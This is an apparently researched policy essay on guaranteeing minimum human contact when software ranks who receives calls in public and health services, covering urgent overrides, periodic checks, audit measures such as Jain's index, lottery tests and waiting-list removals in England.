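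The law took effect on 28 December 2025. It gave companies until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a guide by the certification firm Kiwa. The law applies to large companies and to providers of essential services such as water, electricity and passenger transport, although banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first. It concerns goods and services that customers pay for, so a free programme of support calls would probably fall outside it.

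The law requires companies to meet the 95% target "on average" (*de media*) but doesn't say over what period. If the period is a year, a company with steady demand could connect no requests for 18 days and still comply by connecting every request in time for the rest of the year. The phrase could also mean that the three-minute limit applies to the average wait of the quickest 95%. In that case, if waits followed an exponential distribution, 43% of customers could wait more than three minutes.

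If a customer in Spain complains about the reason for a planned suspension of a continuing service, such as electricity, the company usually can't suspend it until it has given her a reasoned answer. This provision would have mattered to the three people in Arkansas who lost the help they needed to get out of bed.

### When the software misses or misreads a need

A patient with a fever on Duke's line knows something the agent may have missed. The most direct protection is a right to reach a person on request, which lets her act on what she knows. That right doesn't depend on any prediction, so it works even if the software is badly wrong about her.

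The right also needs a maximum wait, or the service could honour it while keeping patients waiting indefinitely. The limit should apply to the total time from the patient's first contact, including every transfer. Otherwise the callers who told Khalsa they had been sent all over the place might wait a long time overall without exceeding the limit at any one stop. The person who answers also needs the authority to change the decision, because someone who can only read out the software's result doesn't protect the patient.

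The main objection is that a universal right to a human can lengthen waits for the people who need one most. On the helpline with one nurse, calls last ten minutes on average. Suppose 0.5 urgent callers ring every ten minutes, and an AI agent normally handles another 0.4 callers with routine questions. The table shows what happens as more routine callers ask for the nurse.

| Routine callers who ask for the nurse | Urgent callers' mean wait, in order of arrival | Urgent callers' mean wait, with priority | Routine callers' mean wait, when urgent callers have priority |
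|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | – |
| A quarter | 15 minutes | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Half | 23 minutes | 14 minutes | 47 minutes |
| All | 90 minutes | 18 minutes | 180 minutes |

Giving urgent callers priority removes most of the harm, but only for callers recognised as urgent. If the agent misreads a caller's fever as routine, she waits with the routine callers, for up to three hours on average. The guarantee exists for people like her, but it protects them less as more people use it. Staff can reduce this problem by asking everyone who requests a nurse a few fixed safety questions, and moving a caller up the queue if any answer is worrying, whatever the agent concluded.

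A service can also use some of the time its software saves to provide guaranteed human help. If Duke set aside a tenth of its projected 7,200 hours for patients who ask for a nurse, that would cover 4,320 ten-minute calls a year, or about 12 a day. The support-queue model described earlier would keep more people with the AI to shorten the queue, but it assumes the platform predicts well who gains from a human. The guarantee is meant to cover cases where the platform predicts poorly.

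A guaranteed maximum wait has the problem seen with England's four-hour target, where staff prioritised patients close to the limit over some new arrivals. A right that people must ask for favours those who are confident, speak the language well and know the right exists.

### People who never ask

Some people who need help won't request it. They may be depressed, afraid of losing a benefit or unaware that anything is wrong. Software that relies on contact from clients may treat their silence as a sign that they are doing well, or remove them from consideration, as SAHELI did with women who had stopped listening. A better guarantee for these people is a periodic check by a person, whatever their score.

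In the programme with 100 clients and 20 weekly calls, checking each client every 20 weeks takes five calls a week, or a quarter of the budget. The guarantee should set a maximum gap between checks instead of an average share of calls, because the aim is to limit how long a problem can go unnoticed. If a problem starts at a random time between checks, the client waits ten weeks on average for the next check, and 20 at worst.

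The case against these calls is that most will find nothing wrong. If 5% of clients have a hidden problem when their check is due, staff make 20 calls, on average, to find one. Had staff used a ranking to decide whom to call, those 20 calls might have helped several people whose problems were already visible. The checks are worth more where a hidden problem is serious and lasting, as with a disabled client whose carer has stopped coming, than where the harm is small or the client would soon recover without help.

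Automated calls could do some of the checking more cheaply. Piette and colleagues' patients answered questions every day, more often than any staff could have called them. But automated checks depend on people picking up and answering accurately, and they cover only problems their designers thought of. A service could combine frequent automated calls with less frequent calls from staff to everyone, starting with people who have stopped answering the automated ones.

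The person making the check should speak to the client before seeing her score. A caller who already knows that she has a low risk score may ask fewer questions and accept vague answers. If the score is wrong, the check then uses staff time only to repeat the mistake.

### Short programmes

Because a debt counter can be slow to take effect, a long-run minimum share offers little protection in a short programme. In a ten-week therapy service, a low-ranked patient may still be waiting for her first call when the course ends. A maximum gap of ten weeks is hardly better, because the service can meet that limit by calling her in the final week.

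Dated promises work better, such as a live call by the end of week 2 and another by the end of week 6. In the clinic with 22.5 therapist hours a week and 100 patients, ten patients start each week. Guaranteeing each patient two 15-minute calls takes five hours a week, or 22% of the therapists' time, and the software can assign the rest.

One argument against early guarantees is that they use therapists' time before anyone knows who needs it. In the pain trial, the software could track a patient's progress before deciding, and a fixed call in week 2 removes some of that freedom. But software has the least information about a patient at the start, so a therapist's judgement also adds most then. A more practical difficulty is that many patients may start at once. If all 100 start in the same week, their first calls take 25 hours, more than the therapists have in a week, so the clinic could keep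 a two-week deadline but not a one-week one.

When people need help only once, such as a single session with a housing adviser, the service has to promise either a maximum wait, as a helpline does, or a known chance of getting the session.

### Urgent need

No floor should stop staff from helping someone in danger. If a client tells a caseworker that she is thinking of suicide, her call should come before everyone else's, including calls that are due that day under a maximum gap. Staff should meet urgent needs first, then the floors, and then follow the software's ranking. They should be able to use this override whatever the client's score, since a wrongly low score may be why nobody has helped her yet.

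The argument against an override is that it can gradually use up the calls that the floors guarantee. In the programme with 100 clients, floors of 0.1 take ten of the 20 weekly calls, so the programme can make up to ten urgent calls a week and still meet every guarantee. If urgent needs arise independently and average six a week, there will be more than ten in about 4% of weeks, or roughly two weeks a year. If they average eight, there will be more than ten in 18% of weeks, and clients at the floor will often get their calls late.

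Staff may also exaggerate a client's need so that she gets a call, as they may under a ranking. A strict definition of urgency limits this but may exclude a real emergency that nobody foresaw. A cap on the number of urgent calls is worse, because it fails in the weeks when the danger is greatest. It is safer to let staff act first and have a senior colleague review the reasons afterwards. Any client whose promised call was displaced should go to the front of the following week's list. If the override regularly uses calls needed to meet the floors, the programme has promised more than it can deliver, and it should add staff or openly lower the floors.

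A programme can combine several of these protections. Suppose urgent needs and requests for a person take an average of four calls a week each. Checking on every client once every 20 weeks adds at most five calls a week, so at least seven of the 20 weekly calls remain for the ranking. In practice the checks would take fewer than five, because a client who has recently had an urgent or requested call doesn't need a separate check. If the eight urgent and requested calls were spread across clients at random, the checks would take only about two calls a week, leaving ten for the ranking. The more those eight calls go to the same few clients, the closer the checks come to taking all five.

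## Checking that the guarantee is kept

A programme may report that 98% of its clients received their guaranteed service, but that figure depends on whom it counts as a client and what it counts as service. An outside reviewer should recalculate it from the underlying records:

- everyone eligible in each week, with the date each person joined, the date she left and the reason
- each attempt to reach a client, with its time and result
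- each completed contact and how long it lasted
- each change to the floors, the weights or the eligibility rules, with its date and the person who approved it
- for a lottery, each client's chance in every draw

The programme should save a copy of the register every week, because the current register doesn't show who has left. Call times and lengths should come from the phone system where possible, since staff may fill in their own notes later. The reviewer can also phone a random sample of clients and ask about their last recorded conversation. If one in ten of those conversations never happened, a sample of 30 clients has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Clients forget calls, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a record is false, but it is a reason to look further.

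### What each measure can miss

The simplest measure is the share of eligible people who were never served, but it counts someone who had a single call in a year as served. The longest gap between calls covers that case, provided that it includes waits that haven't ended. Software that measures only completed gaps leaves out a client who has never had a call, because she has none.

A floor violation occurs when someone doesn't receive the guaranteed minimum service. As Herlihy and colleagues note, a yes-or-no test for each person doesn't show how far an allocation falls short, so the reviewer should also record how late each call was.

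Two other measures describe how evenly the programme spreads its calls. Earth mover's distance from equal service is proportional to the number of calls that would have to move from one client to another to give everyone the same total. (The formula printed by Herlihy and colleagues takes the absolute value only after adding up all the differences. That gives zero for any two policies with the same number of calls, so a reviewer should take it at each step.) The other is Jain's index, which Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure Of Fairness And Discrimination For Resource Allocation*, proposed for shared computer systems. If n people receive amounts x1 to xn, it is:

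J = (x1 + x2 + … + xn)² / [n × (x1² + x2² + … + xn²)]

The index is 1 when everyone gets the same amount. If k people share everything equally and the rest get nothing, it is k/n.

The table applies these measures to five ways of making 20 calls a week to 100 clients for 50 weeks. Each client is promised a gap of no more than ten weeks between calls, and distance is shown as a percentage of the ranking's distance.

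| Allocation | Clients never called | Longest run of weeks without a call | Clients whose promise was broken | Distance from equal service | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rota | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| A call every ten weeks for 80 clients, the rest to 20 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Equal calls for 90 clients, none for ten | 10 | 50 | 10 | 12.5% | 0.90 |
| Weekly calls for ten weeks to 20 clients at a time | 0 | 40 | 100 | 0% | 1.00 |
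| Ranking alone | 80 | 50 | 80 | 100% | 0.20 |

Both measures of evenness give the programme that never calls ten people a better score than the one that keeps every promise. They also give a perfect score to a programme that leaves everyone without calls for months, because they don't account for timing.

As a partial remedy, Jain, Chiu and Hawe suggest measuring each person's service as a fraction of what she needs and capping that fraction at 1. If the reviewer defines need as the five calls that the programme owes each client over 50 weeks, the second programme's index rises to 1.00, while the third's stays at 0.90. The index still does not reflect when clients receive their calls.

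It has other flaws. *How to measure efficiency?* (2007) points out that it can fall when one person gains and nobody loses, and that an allocation that does the most for the worst-off can score below another. A programme can also get a perfect score of 1.00 by neglecting everyone equally, for example by calling each client only once a year.

The last measure is the service rate of the worst-served class, such as a district or an age group. It can reveal a neglected group but, like a group guarantee, it can miss individuals who get nothing.

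### A policy that starved one class

Software can starve a class of users even if nobody intended it. Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, trained policies to accept or reject simulated tasks as they arrived. Four classes of task competed for four resources. Tasks in two of the classes were worth a quarter as much as the others and took twice as long. One comparison policy, a neural network, was trained five times with different random seeds, and in four of those runs it starved a low-value class.

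The policy that caused the starvation also produced less total value than accepting tasks in order of arrival, averaging 78% of the upper bound compared with 89%.

The worst-served class had a mean service rate of 7.4% over five runs, which hides the fact that the rate was about 37% in one run and almost zero in the other four. Because results can vary this much between runs, a reviewer should test the version of the software that the programme uses, and test it again whenever the programme retrains it.

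Jain's index was 0.50 in the four bad runs, low enough to raise suspicion. With four classes, the index is 0.50 when two get equal service and two get none, so the other low-value class probably got very little too. But Dehghan and colleagues warn that the index can stay high while one class is poorly served, and they report the worst-served class separately. If a policy gives one class no service and serves the others equally, the index is 0.75 with four classes and 0.90 with ten.

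### Testing a lottery

Some clients will wait a long time for a call even if the programme keeps its guarantee, so a reviewer can't check a lottery by looking for long waits alone. If 100 clients each have a 0.1 chance of a call every week, on average about 6 or 7 will have had no call after 26 weeks. The expected number is lower if spare calls raise some clients' chances above 0.1.

The next table assumes that everyone has exactly the minimum chance, which gives the programme the benefit of the doubt.

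| Clients with no call after 26 weeks | Probability of at least that many if the promise is kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 7 | 47% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 12 | 2.8% |
| 15 | 0.2% |

Fifteen would be strong evidence of a breach, because that many would occur only about once in 500 half-years if the programme kept its guarantee. About fifteen would be expected if the real weekly chance were 0.07.

One client going without a call does not prove a breach, since this will almost always happen to at least one client. If she complains, the reviewer should look up her recorded chance of a call for each week. A chance below 0.1 in any week is a breach, even if she later received a call.

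The test can miss a small excluded group. If the software gave five clients no chance of a call, about 11 of the 100 would have had none after 26 weeks, which could still happen by chance. A second half-year would settle the question, because in a fair lottery fewer than one client in 100 should go a whole year without a call, and the probability of five or more doing so is less than one in 10,000.

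The reviewer should choose the period and the cut-off before looking at the results, because checking every week and stopping at the worst moment would produce false alarms. The expected number of clients with no call must also account for people who joined late. It is the sum of 0.9^w over all clients, where w is the number of weeks each has been enrolled. If half the clients had been enrolled for only ten weeks, about 21 would be expected to have had no call, so finding 15 would be no cause for concern. If the lottery also has a maximum gap, the reviewer can look for anyone who went longer than that without a call.

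### Promises kept only on paper

**Unanswered calls.** The programme may count attempted calls as service. A large drop in compliance when the reviewer counts only completed contacts is a sign of this. If a client answers 60% of calls, five attempts in a row will fail only 1% of the time. So if several clients have had five attempts and no conversation, the programme probably has wrong numbers for them or is calling at hours when they can't answer.

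**Removals from the list.** A programme can eliminate a broken promise by removing the client. The reviewer can detect unexplained removals by checking whether the register balances:

unexplained removals = clients at the start + new clients − recorded departures − clients at the end

If a programme starts with 100 clients, adds 12, records nine departures and ends with 95, eight people have disappeared without explanation.

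NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026) applies this calculation to England's waiting list for planned hospital treatment. The list counts "pathways", and one patient can have several. The health minister Karin Smyth (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *NHS: Waiting Lists*, that there were 21.8 million removals in 2025/26, of which 3.18 million were unreported.

Many unreported removals are legitimate. Hospitals may record a treatment too late for the monthly figures, delete a duplicate or discharge someone who missed a first appointment. NHS England found that at least 73% of unreported removals in 2025 involved some hospital activity, compared with at least 87% of reported completions. Only half of the reported completions happened because the patient had started treatment, and 29% followed a decision not to treat. A reviewer should therefore check the reasons for reported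 completions as well as unreported removals.

A modest rise in unreported removals from a waiting list can look like progress. Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* (2025) gives an average of about 245,000 unreported removals a month, while the list fell by about 30,000 between April and May 2025. A 12% rise in unreported removals would have been enough to produce that fall.

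Payments can strengthen the temptation. *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), an annex to an opposition MP's letter to the statistics regulator, collects government answers about a scheme to check the waiting list for errors. Hospitals received £33 for each additional pathway they closed above an agreed baseline. The scheme paid £32.5 million in 2025/26, but the health department didn't hold a central count of the pathways removed. MPs also couldn't find out how many patients had been told about their removal or later returned to a list. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether hospitals removed people wrongly.

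The reviewer should phone a sample of people who have left the register and ask whether they still want help. Removals that cluster just before clients' deadlines are especially suspicious. Anyone removed by mistake should return with her original start date, so that the time she has already waited still counts, and the reviewer should check that she is back on the list. *Woman still waiting for knee surgery despite Ombudsman intervention* (Price, 2026) describes a patient in Wales who lost her place without being told and regained it after an Ombudsman investigation, but learned months later that she was "not on anybody's list".

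Staff can meet a deadline with a token call that is too short to help. The reviewer should compare the length of calls made only because of the guarantee with that of calls made because of the ranking. If the guaranteed calls typically last one minute and the others ten, the guaranteed calls are probably a formality. Setting a minimum length is a poor solution because some clients need only a minute and staff might stretch calls to reach it. It would be better to count a contact as completed only if the client had a chance to describe a problem.

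**Bunching** of calls just before the deadline, like the spike at four hours in English emergency departments, shows that the deadline is determining when calls are made. Some rules deliberately wait until a call is due, so bunching isn't itself a breach. But a programme can abuse a minimum share by saving its guaranteed calls for the end of the reporting period. In Herlihy and colleagues' exact plans for two people, the calls added to meet a minimum share fell at the beginning or end. To detect such bunching, the reviewer should count calls in every ten consecutive weeks as well as over the whole period.

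A programme may suspend its floors during a surge and leave them suspended after it ends. The signs are a suspension with no end date, repeated extensions, or a floor in the software that is lower than the one in the leaflet clients receive.

A promise can also lapse without being formally suspended. England has a target for 92% of patients to wait no more than 18 weeks for planned treatment. Kirby reports in *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target* (2026) that the health service hasn't met it for about a decade, and that only about 65% of waits are now within 18 weeks. The Health Foundation's *Two years down, three to go* (2026) examines the government's pledge to restore the standard by July 2029. Kirby reports the think tank's projection that, on recent trends, 92% of patients will be treated within 35 weeks rather than 18.

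### When there are too few calls

Suppose a budget cut reduces the programme's capacity from 20 calls a week to eight. Floors of 0.1 for 100 clients still require ten calls a week, so the committed share is 125% and the programme must break some promises. Unless someone decides which ones, the outcome will depend on how the software handles a shortfall. If it allocates calls by rank, the same low-ranked clients will go without every time. The programme should write its rule for a shortfall in advance so that the reviewer can check whether staff followed it.

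| Rule | New promise | Calls needed a week |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce all floors in proportion | 0.08 calls a week for everyone | 8 |
| Lengthen the gaps | A call at least every 13 weeks for everyone | 7.7 |
| Protect some people first | Every ten weeks for the 30 clients at most risk, every 14 weeks for the other 70 | 8 |

A proportional cut multiplies each floor by the calls available divided by the calls owed, here 8/10. Each client gets the same fraction of what they are owed, as do the two friends in Wintein and Heilmann's debtor example. If the programme had promised 0.3 calls a week to 30 clients and 0.1 to the rest, it would owe 16 calls and, with only 8 available, would have to halve both floors. This rule works badly when a smaller amount of help is useless, as with half a course of therapy. The service should then give full courses to fewer people and choose them by need or by lot.

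For a lottery, the same cut lowers the guaranteed weekly chance to 0.08. About 11 clients, instead of 6 or 7, can then be expected to go 26 weeks without a call, so the reviewer has to raise the cut-off for the test.

Lengthening the gaps spreads the loss in the same way but gives clients a limit they can check. A limit of 13 weeks leaves almost no room for absences. The programme would have to promise 15 weeks to allow for a two-week closure.

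Protecting some people first makes sense when a delay would be dangerous for them, but each protected client leaves fewer calls for the others. If the programme kept the ten-week promise for 80 clients, they would take all eight calls a week and the other 20 would get none. The programme should therefore set a lower minimum for the unprotected clients before deciding how many people it can protect.

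All three rules leave almost no calls for the ranking to assign. In the example with 20 Ashas and 80 Binas, eight calls could add 6.4 engaged weeks each week if they all went to Ashas who had lapsed. With a floor of 0.08, they add at most 2.6. Lowering the floor to 0.05, or one call every 20 weeks, would free three calls for the ranking and raise the total to 4.0. A programme might reasonably choose this, but it should tell clients that it has cut their floor by more than the shortage required.

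The decision should also state when the old promise returns. Suppose staff have been calling everyone in turn, eight a week, and capacity then goes back to 20 a week. About 20 clients will have waited more than ten weeks. Staff can call them all in the first week and be back within the old limit by the end of the second, so the programme has little reason to wait more than two weeks to restore the promise.
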